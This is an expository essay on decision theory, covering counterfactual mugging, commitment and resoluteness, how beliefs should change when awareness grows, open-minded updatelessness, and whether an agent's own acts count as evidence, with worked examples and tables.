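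Updateless agents still respond to what they observe. In an example from Wei Dai, balls are drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and the agent is scored on how accurately it states the probability that the next ball is red. The best policy is to report the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, which is 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that updates would report the same probability. The two ways of choosing differ only when the payoff in one case depends on what the agent would do in another.

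### Three claims about commitment

Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that an agent should commit itself to a good policy while it can. The second is that it should keep the commitments it has made. The third, which the updateless view adds, is that it should act on commitments it *would* have made, even if it never had the chance.

Hardly anyone disputes the value of committing in advance. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that can pay $300,000 before Newcomb's problem to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. If it signs, the predictor will expect one-boxing. An agent that follows CDT and thinks the box is otherwise equally likely to be full or empty values refusing the contract at $501,000 and signing it at $700,000, so it signs. The fine then makes one-boxing the better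 act. An agent that follows EDT does not need the contract, because it will one-box anyway.

Keeping a commitment is more controversial, because the agent may gain by breaking it. In a reply to a reader, Carlsmith accepts that if a commitment really removes the other options, an agent that honours it is no longer making a choice. But people usually regard keeping a promise as a choice. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating promise-keeping as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. That is a plausible reason to keep a promise, but it doesn't apply to Nesov's agent, which hasn't made one.

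Carlsmith suspects that much of the remaining dispute is verbal, because everyone agrees that it is better to be the kind of person who pays and disagrees only about whether to call the payment itself rational. This seems right about people who are planning ahead. But someone who has made no plans and is being asked for $100 still has to decide whether to pay, and choosing what to call the payment doesn't settle that.

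### The binding principle

Perhaps these cases show only that being able to commit oneself is useful. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued for this in 2004 with an example about Eve. Satan offers her half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, making infinitely many offers in two minutes. The pieces are worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Accepting any one piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could commit herself to stopping, she could take only the first hundred pieces.

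They concluded that Eve gets into trouble because she cannot bind herself, and that standard decision theory is not at fault. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle: if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents that cannot bind themselves, those results do not count against it.

In the argument about who gets rich, the Binding Principle would excuse EDT's failures but not CDT's. An evidential agent that could bind itself would commit to one-boxing before it saw into the transparent boxes. It would also avoid an expected loss in a case of Arntzenius's, in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. Either way, EDT favours the Red Sox, because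 a win then pays more and a loss costs less. The evidential agent can expect to lose $7 over the series, while a causal agent that always backs the Yankees can expect to gain $7. If the evidential agent could bind itself, it would commit to the Yankees. But binding would not help a causal agent in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born.

Carlsmith doubts that the baseball case works at all. If an agent hears that it will lose its bet and is leaning toward the Red Sox, it can infer that the Yankees will win, which is a reason to switch. Once it leans toward the Yankees, the same reasoning gives it a reason to switch back.

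Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because giving an agent the option of binding itself creates a different decision problem. If a theory leads agents to disaster in one situation, their success in another does not excuse it. He compares the principle to excusing CDT's instability in Damascus because the man could have tossed a coin Death couldn't predict. Agents would also do better if they were omniscient, but that does not excuse a theory that gives bad advice to agents who aren't.

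He does accept a weaker principle, that a bad result does not count against a theory if *no* theory could avoid it without binding. This does not excuse the standard theories, because other rules avoid these disasters. One is Meacham's "committal decision theory", which ranks complete strategies by their expected utility under the agent's initial credences and utilities. A complete strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. The agent performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present problem. It needs no willpower or earlier promise, because the rule applies directly to the act.

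Meacham admits that committal decision theory has odd results of its own. An evidential version recommends one-boxing when the boxes are transparent. It also recommends that an alcoholic go to a bar even if she expects to drink there, because the best strategy is to go and enjoy the atmosphere without drinking.

### Foreseeing later choices or sticking to a plan

The alcoholic ignores what she will actually do, and that is her mistake. Philosophers who study sequences of choices call an agent "sophisticated" if it predicts its later choices and takes them as given when it chooses now. A "resolute" agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out without reconsidering.

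Carlsmith discusses Parfit's hitchhiker, a case that favours resolute agents. An agent is stranded in a desert without cash. A selfish driver who predicts people very accurately will take the agent to the city only if he expects it to withdraw $10,000 there and give it to him. A sophisticated agent that follows EDT or CDT knows it would refuse to pay once it was safe. The driver knows this too, so he leaves the agent to die. If it could, the agent would gladly arrange to be punished for refusing, for example by a bomb strapped to its arm. A resolute agent would pay without such a threat, and Carlsmith asks why anyone's survival should depend on having a bomb available.

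Meacham describes another predicament for sophisticated agents that follow CDT. The man in the Damascus problem is now halfway between the cities, an hour from each. Jackals will eat him if he is still outside at nightfall, five hours away. Each step toward a city makes him more confident that Death is waiting there, so he keeps turning back. He wanders for four hours before heading for the nearer city, although he could foresee all this from the beginning.

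Updateless agents behave like resolute ones, except that they may never have had a plan to stick to.

### Conditioning on the next act or on the whole policy

Everitt and colleagues study agents that repeatedly act and observe the result. To evaluate a policy, such an agent needs a probability for its next observation e, given its history h. They find two natural ways to extend EDT to this setting, and one way to extend CDT:

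- action-evidential: P(e | h, a), which conditions on the next act a
- policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, π), which also conditions on the policy π for all later acts
- causal: P(e | h, do(a)), which intervenes on the next act.

One could define a fourth theory that intervenes on all the later acts as well. Everitt and colleagues prove that this theory is the same as the causal one, because an intervention gives no evidence about anything upstream and later acts cannot affect an earlier observation.

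All these agents are sophisticated, since they may adopt a policy only if they would still want to follow it at every later step. In one example, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. With a 99% accurate predictor, and a box that is equally likely to be full or empty at the outset, the policies have these values in dollars:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
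|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Under the policy-evidential theory, planning to look and then take one box is as good as not looking. But the agent can't adopt this plan, because it would abandon the plan as soon as it saw the contents. Both kinds of evidential agent therefore refuse to look. A resolute agent with the policy-evidential values would keep to the plan, so it could look without harm.

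The two evidential theories give different advice in a version of the smoking lesion problem where a parasite replaces the lesion and stroking a kitten replaces smoking. Half of all agents have the parasite, which lowers an agent's payoff by 10. A doctor will remove it for a fee of 4. Among agents that skip the doctor, all of the healthy ones and 20% of the infected ones meet a kitten. Infected agents stroke the kitten 80% of the time, and healthy agents 20%. Stroking adds 1 to the payoff, but an agent following either theory would refrain, because refraining is evidence that it is healthy.

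The action-evidential agent counts this news only after it has met a kitten. It values skipping the doctor at −4.29, so it pays the fee. The policy-evidential agent counts its policy of not stroking kittens as good news from the start. It values skipping the doctor at −3.55, so it stays at home. Staying at home is a mistake if no predictor is involved, because half the agents are infected whatever their policy, and those that skip the doctor and leave kittens alone lose 5 on average.

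The figure of −3.55 also depends on a technicality. Every agent in the model acts twice, so infected agents that meet no kitten still make an empty second choice, and only half of them happen to match the policy. Without that choice, they would all match it, the value would fall to −5.12, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. The mistake gets worse if the agent conditions instead on what it *would* do if it met a kitten, which is closer to the idea of treating one's policy as evidence of what kind of agent one is. The agent then puts its chance of infection at 20% and the value of skipping the doctor at −2.

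### Favourable and unfavourable changes

A sophisticated agent must also decide how far to trust its future beliefs and desires. Spohn's *Strategic Rationality* builds a general theory around this question. He holds that a strategy should assign acts to the agent's possible future states of mind as well as to external events. The agent judges some of these states superior to others. Learning is normally a favourable change, while forgetting, getting drunk and being brainwashed are unfavourable.

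Two rules then determine the best strategy. The agent must expect to do whatever will seem best to it at the time, but it should evaluate that act from the state of mind it would have reached after all the favourable changes open to it and none of the unfavourable ones.

In Spohn's example, he is going to a dinner party in the country, where he expects to get drunk. He can drive there or take a cab, and he will have his car for the trip home only if he drives.

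| Way there | Way home | Value when sober | Value when drunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cab | Cab | −40 | −40 |
| Car | Cab | −30 | −30 |
| Car | Car | −50 | −5 |

A man who expects to get drunk while out would take his car both ways if he trusted his drunken judgement. If he could rely on himself to stick to a plan, he would drive there and take a cab home. Under Spohn's rules, he should take a cab both ways, because he knows that if he took his car he would drive home drunk, and he judges this by his sober values.

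Spohn applies the theory to repeated prisoner's dilemmas and suggests that it also covers repeated Newcomb problems. When he wrote this paper, he still accepted two-boxing in a single Newcomb problem. Before the later rounds, an agent can believe that its choices in them will correlate with the forecasts. Yet when each round arrives, it will regard the forecast as fixed and take both boxes. Spohn calls this a trap and considers the later state of mind inferior. In the superior state, the agent's utilities have changed so that each act is worth what it seemed worth in advance, which makes one-boxing better.

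An agent that merely judged the later state to be worse would still expect to two-box. Spohn therefore proposes that recognising the trap should itself change a rational agent's utilities. He admits this may sound miraculous, but thinks it is easier to accept if we distinguish how people evaluate an act from how strongly they feel moved to perform it.

A more basic objection is that the proposal seems to avoid Newcomb's problem instead of solving it. Agents in Newcomb's problem are supposed to want only money, so an agent that has come to value one-boxing for other reasons no longer faces that problem. Spohn says that external punishments for defecting avoid the prisoner's dilemma in the same way, because they change what the players want. It seems to make no difference that the change here comes from within the agent.

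Spohn's distinction is still useful for the mugging, where the answer depends on whether learning how the coin landed is a favourable change. By his usual standard it is, because the agent is better informed, so the agent should trust its present judgement and keep the $100. He allows that some information, such as what one reads in a friend's diary, may be unwelcome enough to leave a person in an inferior state. But the updateless agent denies only that the information should change its policy, and does not object to having it.

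### Paying for a world that is not actual

An agent that hands over the $100 knows that the coin landed tails and that it will get nothing in return. This violates William MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, discussed by Carlsmith, under which you should choose the option that brings the most if you are certain what each one will bring. Violating the principle can lead to much worse outcomes than losing $100. Carlsmith imagines aliens who will invade only if they predict that you won't respond by destroying the world. They predict that you won't, and they invade. Destroying the world at that point would carry out a policy whose only purpose was to prevent the invasion.

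Meacham asks why an agent should follow its initial credences and not its current ones. He replies that anyone who assumes that reasonable acts are those with the highest expected utility by current credences is taking the standard theory for granted. His reply is fair, but the updateless view still needs support from elsewhere. Meacham relies on how intuitive its verdicts are, but he counts one-boxing with transparent boxes among the counterintuitive ones.

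A commenter on Nesov's post offered a more familiar case. While you are out, a neighbour spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a lottery, knowing that one of them will win $10,000. He picks the losing one and asks for his money back. Most people would probably repay him, although they gain nothing by it. But others pointed out that people have continuing relationships with their neighbours, and that it isn't clear he would have kept the winnings from someone unwilling to repay him.

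Carlsmith replies to people who take one box in the ordinary problem but refuse to violate Guaranteed Payoffs. He imagines that your great-grandfather, who was good at predicting people, left the boxes in the attic. You take only the opaque box downstairs, open it and find the million. You can still go back upstairs for the $1,000. If you would, you are in effect a two-boxer, and your great-grandfather would probably have foreseen it. So one-boxing with opaque boxes pays only if you would still leave the $1,000 behind after looking, or can never return for it.

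This makes a good case for leaving the $1,000 behind and for paying the driver in the city. In both cases the agent is better off, even now, than it would probably have been with a different policy. In the mugging, the agent that pays is $100 worse off, so paying makes sense only if the agent cares about how it would have fared if the coin had landed heads.

Even an agent that does care about this needs to know which other predictors it might have met. Another commenter imagined one that gives $10,000 to anybody who would have refused to pay Nesov's. If an agent has probability p of meeting this predictor and 1 − p of meeting Nesov's, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) on average and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent can't ignore the other predictor just because Nesov's has appeared, since it is not supposed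 to revise its probabilities after seeing which one it meets. To justify paying, it has to argue that rewards for refusing were always less likely.

Carlsmith thinks it is very unclear which earlier point of view the agent should adopt. It could go back to just before the coin toss, to its childhood, when it may have had foolish beliefs, or to an imagined state in which it knew nothing, perhaps not even basic logic. Nesov's agent never knew about the offer without also knowing how the coin had landed, so the calculation that gives $4,950 uses a state of knowledge the agent was never in. If it went back to the beliefs it held just before the predictor spoke, it might find that it had never considered such an offer.

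## What should change when the agent had never thought of predictors before?

Going back to earlier probabilities helps an agent only if those probabilities covered the problem it now faces. Many people have never considered whether somebody could predict their choices until they hear of Newcomb's problem, so they have no earlier probability for a reliable predictor, not even a low one. Philosophers and economists use the term "awareness growth" for when someone conceives of a possibility to which they had never assigned a probability.

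Ordinary learning can't add a possibility the agent has never thought of. An agent that learns E and updates by conditioning gives each proposition X the new credence P(X | E). It discards the possibilities that E rules out and scales up its credences in the rest until they add up to 1. Even a possibility the agent has thought of will stay at 0 if it starts there. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe the Bayesian universe as shrinking with each discovery, although people often get used to things they once couldn't have imagined.

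In Karni and Vierø's model, a state assigns one consequence to every act. Newcomb's problem has two acts and four possible payoffs, so there are 4² = 16 conceivable states. An agent that has never thought of predictors gives credence to only two of them, one where the opaque box is full and one where it is empty. It gives none to the state in which one-boxing would bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. Karni and Vierø would call the discovery that this state is possible a new "link" between acts and consequences. French doctors in Panama lacked such a link when they stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, because they didn't know that mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever.

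A follower of CDT will object that Newcomb's problem has no such link, because the choice cannot change what is in the box. It is more neutral to treat the predictor as a new hypothesis about how the box came to be full or empty.

### Expansion and refinement

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways awareness can grow. Suppose you think the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. If it occurs to you that the film might be a drama, you have added a possibility that excludes the old ones, which is an expansion. If it occurs to you that the language might be easy or difficult, you have split the old possibilities into finer ones, which is a refinement.

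An agent can think of a predictor as dividing the possibilities it had already considered or as adding a new one. If it had considered only whether the opaque box was full or empty, the idea of a forecast splits each of those possibilities in two. If it had listed ways somebody might have decided whether to fill the box, the predictor adds another to the list.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø propose a rule for making room for a new possibility. If P is the agent's credence before its awareness grows and P⁺ its credence afterwards, then for any two old possibilities A and B with positive credence,

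P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Conditioning redistributes the probability of excluded possibilities among the remaining ones, in proportion to their existing probabilities. The new rule, "reverse Bayesianism", gives probability to the new possibility by reducing all the old ones by the same proportion. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences, chiefly that a discovery should not change how the agent ranks two acts whose outcomes differ only in states it already knew about.

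Suppose an agent is 60% confident that somebody tossed a fair coin to decide whether to fill the opaque box, and 40% confident that nobody put anything in it. The chance of a full box is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 whatever the agent does, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Now the agent thinks of a new hypothesis, that a 90% accurate predictor decided whether to fill the box, and gives it a credence of 0.5. The agent divides the remaining 0.5 between the two old hypotheses in the same 3:2 ratio as before.

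| How the box was filled | Credence before | Credence after | Chance it is full if the agent takes one box | Chance it is full if the agent takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a coin toss | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Not at all | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| By a predictor | None | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the choice gives no evidence about which hypothesis is true, the chance of a full box is now 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60 given one-boxing and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20 given two-boxing. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $600,000 and taking both is worth $201,000, a difference of $399,000 in favour of one box. CDT still recommends taking both, so two agents can revise their credences in the same way and still disagree about what to choose.

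The ratio between the old hypotheses, a coin toss and an empty box, doesn't affect the choice here, because under either one taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. If r is the agent's credence in the predictor, EDT favours one-boxing by 800,000r − 1,000 dollars, so it recommends one box whenever r is above 1 in 800. Reverse Bayesianism does not specify r. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this but deny that it is a serious limitation, since ordinary Bayesianism doesn't specify an agent's starting probabilities either. That is a fair comparison, but the agent still has no guidance on r, the one number its decision depends on.

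### When the ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new idea is evidence for one old possibility over another. Suppose you see your partner go into your best friend's house after telling you she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party for you. An affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship, even though you have only become aware of a new possibility.

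Refinements can have the same effect. Suppose it occurs to you that a film's language might be easy or difficult. You may then recall that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, expect easy language, and so become more confident that the film is a thriller than that it is a comedy.

One could defend the rule by splitting the change into two steps. The agent first makes room for the new idea by scaling down its old probabilities in proportion, then learns something from the idea. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the two steps that could count as learning. They conclude that the ratio between two old probabilities should stay the same only when the new idea is irrelevant to comparing them.

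Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, presents two cases that cast doubt on even this restricted rule. In one, you are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then you realise there might be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to toss a fair coin that you believe has a lion on the tails side. Then you realise that some coins have Stonehenge there instead.

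| | Old possibilities, each with credence ½ | New possibility | Ratio that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singer | Landlord; Bob | Another tenant | Landlord to Bob |
| The coin | Heads; lion | Stonehenge | Heads to tails |

Before you thought of the new possibilities, you gave "Bob" the same credence as "a tenant", and "lion" the same credence as "tails". Keeping every old ratio would therefore leave no probability for the other tenant or for Stonehenge. In the first case, it is natural to become more confident that the singer is a tenant. But if you gave Stonehenge a credence of 0.2 and kept heads and lion equal at 0.4 each, you would think a fair coin had a 60% chance of landing tails. The two cases have the same form, so no purely formal rule can give the right answer in both.

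The agent with the boxes has a similar choice to make. Before it thought of the predictor, its credences in a full box and an empty one were in the ratio 3:7. Afterwards, its credence in a full box is 0.2 + 0.4q, where q is its credence that it will take one box. This equals the old value of 0.3 only if q is 0.25. To keep both the ratio of full to empty and the ratio between its two old hypotheses, the agent would have to be 25% sure of one-boxing, and it is absurd that merely having a new idea should require this. It seems better to keep the ratio between the hypotheses, as in the case of the singer, and let the credence in a full box change.

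Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. If you had visited Bob's small flat for years, you would be astonished to discover another tenant, but you would hardly be surprised to discover one on your first visit to a large shared house. Your state of mind must differ between the two cases. Someone who would shrug on learning that a machine can forecast their choices differs in the same way from someone who would be amazed, even if neither has ever thought about the possibility.

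### Leaving room for "something else"

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the orthodox Bayesian view that the space of possibilities never changes. On this view, the agent always had some credence in a "catch-all" proposition, which says that something other than the possibilities it has in mind is true. All awareness growth is then refinement. In the example, the agent would have started with 0.3 for the coin, 0.2 for the empty box and 0.5 for "some other way", and thinking of the predictor would split "some other way" into finer possibilities.

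Many philosophers reject catch-alls because an agent can't say what they contain and so has no basis for assigning them a probability. De Canson answers that one can have evidence about a proposition without knowing its content. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a book, you have reason to think it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems, even if you can't name another genre. Familiar hypotheses aren't always easier to judge, either. A layperson who hears the names of two physics theories may understand them no better than "some other theory".

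This is a good defence of catch-alls as objects of belief, but an agent also needs to know what they imply for its choice. To evaluate one-boxing, it must estimate the chance that the box is full if somebody decided the contents in "some other way" and the agent takes one box. An agent that has never thought of predictors would presumably give the same estimate for taking both boxes, and so take both. De Canson's proposal addresses how to represent awareness growth, but not whether the agent may change its estimate when it thinks of a predictor.

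### What the arguments for conditioning support

Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, looks for an answer in six existing arguments for conditioning. All six support the same rule for new evidence. When Pettigrew extends them to awareness growth, they support three different rules:

- *Anything Goes.* Two of the arguments ask which plan for revising beliefs has the highest expected value by the agent's present credences. These credences don't cover the ways in which its awareness might grow, so the calculation can't begin and the arguments impose no constraint.
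- *Weak Reflection.* Two others require the agent's present credences to be a weighted average of those it might come to have. This permits almost any response to one discovery, provided that a response to some other possible discovery balances it.
- *Conservatism.* The last two require the agent to keep all its old credences, but only in cases of refinement. In cases of expansion, they also impose no constraint.

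If the agent with the catch-all had thought that its choice was no evidence about the box, conservatism would require it to keep thinking so after splitting "some other way" into a predictor and the rest. EDT would then still recommend taking both boxes until the agent learned something new, such as the predictor's record.

Pettigrew thinks Conservatism is too strict. Suppose you are equally confident that your friend Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then discover that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a credence of ¼, because that is what you would have done if you had known about them from the start. This makes "liberal" twice as likely as "conservative", so it violates reverse Bayesianism too.

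On Pettigrew's account, an agent's old credences have authority only as long as the agent continues to see the world through them. They can lose that authority when the agent thinks of a new possibility and realizes it would have started with different credences had it thought of the possibility earlier. Usually this affects only some of the agent's credences. Learning about a new political position, for example, gives an agent no reason to revise its estimate of the number of white rhinos.

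An expansion can also reveal a definite fault in the old credences. If the agent with the boxes kept its credences of 0.6 and 0.4 after thinking of the predictor, it would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if somebody tossed a coin, and 40 cents for a bet that returns $1 if nobody filled the box. Together these bets break even if either hypothesis is true and lose $1 if there was a predictor, so the agent risks a loss with no chance of a gain.

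Pettigrew suggests that an agent whose old credences have lost their authority might choose new starting credences over the larger set of possibilities, and then condition them on all its evidence. This suits Newcomb's problem well, because people usually learn of the predictor from someone who describes its record. Once they have starting credences about the predictor, they can treat this testimony as ordinary evidence.

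### Expecting to discover something

An agent that has often been surprised can expect to be surprised again. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which the agent bases the probability of the catch-all on how often it has overlooked things before. But as Pettigrew points out, an agent can't plan its response to a specific new idea without already having had that idea.

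In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) extend their earlier model to agents that anticipate discoveries. They add a consequence called "none of the above" and give it a utility, which reflects whether the agent looks forward to the unknown or fears it. Their example is a choice between an established medicine and a new one that may have unforeseen effects. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old medicine works 60% of the time. The new one works 70% of the time, fails 10% of the time and does something unforeseen in the other 20%. If the unforeseen effect has utility u, the new medicine is worth 0.7 + 0.2u, so it is the better choice if u is above −0.5.

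After a discovery, the ratios between the agent's probabilities for the states it could already fully describe stay the same, but the agent may think that more or less remains unknown than it did before. For example, finding a new region of the Earth leaves less to explore, while discovering the structure of DNA revealed more that people didn't know.

This model is of only limited help with predictors because it deals with unknown consequences, but all four payoffs in Newcomb's problem are familiar sums of money. The agent has instead overlooked a way its choice might be connected with those payoffs. It can't work out whether the missing connection favours one box or two just from knowing that it may have overlooked something.

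### Updateless agents that have new ideas

Awareness growth is especially difficult for updateless agents, which keep judging policies by the probabilities they began with. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what such an agent should do when it thinks of something that would have changed its preferred policy. They worry that competition might push early advanced AI systems to make commitments before thinking of everything relevant.

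A "closed-minded" agent ignores the new idea and follows its original policy. This isn't always possible, since the agent may discover that the rules forbid an act its policy requires. An "open-minded" agent asks what probabilities it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows whichever policy consistent with its past actions is best by those probabilities. It does not condition on what it has observed since the start.

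Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. A perfect predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. Alice gets 0 if she dares and it swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if they crash. The predictor dares unless it foresees that Alice would dare in response. If Alice decides after seeing it dare, she will swerve, since −1 is better than −10. The predictor foresees this, so it dares and she gets −1. If her policy is instead to dare whatever happens, the predictor swerves and she gets 0.

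Now suppose the predictor might be "crazy", meaning that it dares no matter what Alice would do. If the probability of this is c, always daring is worth −10c and swerving in response to daring is worth −1, so always daring is better only if c is below 1/10.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare whatever happens and expects the predictor to swerve. When it dares instead, she realizes for the first time that it might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she dares and may crash. If she is open-minded, she works out what c should have been at the beginning. Reverse Bayesianism can't help her, because she had only one hypothesis about the predictor and so no ratio of probabilities to preserve. If she thinks she should have considered both kinds of predictor equally likely, always daring was worth −5, so she swerves.

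She is still updateless, however. If she decides that c should have been 0.05, then always daring was worth −0.5, so she dares. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so she can infer that she is facing a crazy one and is about to crash. Open-mindedness lets her correct for a possibility she had overlooked, but like any updateless agent, she can still do badly by ignoring what she has seen.

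The same reasoning applies to the agent with the boxes, even if both boxes are transparent and it thinks of the predictor only after seeing the million. With the credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, a policy of leaving the $1,000 behind if the million is there had an expected value at the outset of 0.6 × 1,000,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 = $600,400, compared with $201,000 for always taking both. An open-minded updateless agent will therefore leave the $1,000 behind.

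### Exploiting an open mind

A normal predictor can take advantage of Alice's willingness to reconsider. It knows that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares. She gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have received if she had never reconsidered. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making the agent aware of something, and the agent's revised policy then does worse against that adversary than the original would have.

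They therefore define two open-minded versions of updatelessness. The "ex ante optimal" version always adopts the policy that is best by the revised starting probabilities. The "unexploitable" version does so too, unless this would make the agent exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before its awareness grew. If c should have been ½, they have these values for Alice:

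| Version | Response to daring | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante optimal | Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unexploitable | Dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |

When c is above 1/10, no version can both avoid exploitation and be ex ante optimal. To avoid exploitation, Alice must dare after seeing the predictor dare, but the best policy by her revised probabilities is to swerve. Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version. This seems right, since avoiding exploitation means accepting a much larger expected loss to deny one kind of opponent a small gain.

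They accept that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to make itself closed-minded. It might do so to save computation, or because it fears that new ideas will lead it to beliefs or preferences it now rejects. It might also expect other agents to respond better to a fixed policy, which they can simulate more easily.

### How much else may the agent revise?

Abram Demski begins *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) with a variation on counterfactual mugging. You pay the predictor after it tells you that the coin landed tails. A week later it asks again, and explains that it is using the same toss. Your original probabilities still make heads and tails equally likely, so the calculation hasn't changed and you pay again. If the predictor asks for $100 on the same terms every week for a year, you will pay $5,200 over a toss you knew from the start had landed tails.

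Awareness growth alone doesn't seem to solve this problem. Even if you had never imagined repeated requests based on one toss, imagining them now gives you no reason to think you should have expected tails. One of the people who made the original proposal commented on Demski's post that they had also meant to allow revisions based on reflection about how to set starting probabilities. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page that Demski edited in 2026, defines the idea more broadly, as allowing some changes in probability without fully updating on the evidence. Allowing more changes lets an agent learn better but makes it less reliable about paying.

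Another commenter on the 2024 post welcomed interpreting updateless choice as a kind of bargaining. The agent in the heads world and the agent in the tails world can be pictured as parties to a deal in which one pays so that the other can collect. A party that has paid every week for a year might reasonably want different terms. Demski continued this line of work in *Geometric UDT* (2025).

The comments also mention lizards that reward only agents who always refuse counterfactual muggings in other worlds. An open-minded agent that had never thought of such lizards must now decide what probability it should have given them. If that probability is high enough, the agent should stop paying, as with the rival predictor that pays people who would have refused Nesov's. But if the agent assigned high probabilities too readily, anyone could make it refuse by describing such lizards.

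## Can an agent learn a correct model of itself and its predictors from experience?

Experience may correct an agent's badly chosen initial probabilities. That experience consists of the agent's acts and what it observed after each one. Researchers agree that the observations are evidence about the world, but disagree about whether the acts are too.

### Two ways of learning from past acts

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, argue that an agent should learn nothing about the world from its own acts. They consider agents that have several built-in behaviours and don't know which one suits their environment. Suppose a robot in a maze thinks the exit is equally likely to be on the left or the right. It has one behaviour suited to a left exit, which is to turn left, and one suited to a right exit, which is to turn right. It picks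 one at random and turns left. If it treated this turn as ordinary evidence, it would become certain that the exit was on the left, because a robot with the behaviour suited to a right exit would never have turned left. But it picked the behaviour at random, so the turn is no evidence of where the exit is.

Ortega and Braun compare the robot to a statistician who uses her model to simulate data. She would never add the simulated figures to her real data. But if she sends them to a source that produces new data in response, she must remember what she sent to interpret the reply. Similarly, an agent must remember its past acts to interpret its observations. *Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) describes the aim as predicting effects from causes, rather than predicting both acts and observations.

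Let λ be a hypothesis with starting probability w(λ), and let h be the history before a given round. Each hypothesis gives a probability for the agent's next act, a, and for the observation that follows it, e. Under Ortega and Braun's "Bayesian control rule", the probability of λ after several rounds is proportional to

w(λ) × Π λ(e | h, a),

where the product runs over the rounds so far. The agent then draws a hypothesis at random, using these probabilities, and acts in the way that suits it. In a longer paper, *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008), they prove that under "mild assumptions" such an agent ends up behaving like one designed for its actual environment. Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, is more modest and describes the convergence result there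 as covering a very restricted case.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, take the opposite view. Their "embedded Bayesian agents" have hypotheses about whole universes, each of which contains the agent itself. The probability of λ is then proportional to

w(λ) × Π λ(a | h) × λ(e | h, a).

The additional factor, λ(a | h), is the probability that the agent would act as it did if λ were true. An act that λ made likely therefore counts in favour of λ.

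The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent gives equal credence to two universes. In the friendly universe, both players are of a kind that cooperates 90% of the time, and in the hostile one they are of a kind that cooperates 10% of the time. Within each universe, the players choose independently.

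| | Acts as interventions | Acts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the friendly universe, given that the agent cooperates | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Chance that the other player cooperates if the agent does | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Chance that the other player cooperates if the agent defects | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Expected reward for cooperating | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Expected reward for defecting | 2.00 | 1.36 |

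An agent that maximises expected reward will defect if it treats its acts as interventions and cooperate if it treats them as evidence. This difference also affects what it learns from the result. When the agent cooperates and the other player defects, its credence in the friendly universe falls to 0.10 if it treats its own act as an intervention, but only to 0.50 if it treats the act as evidence.

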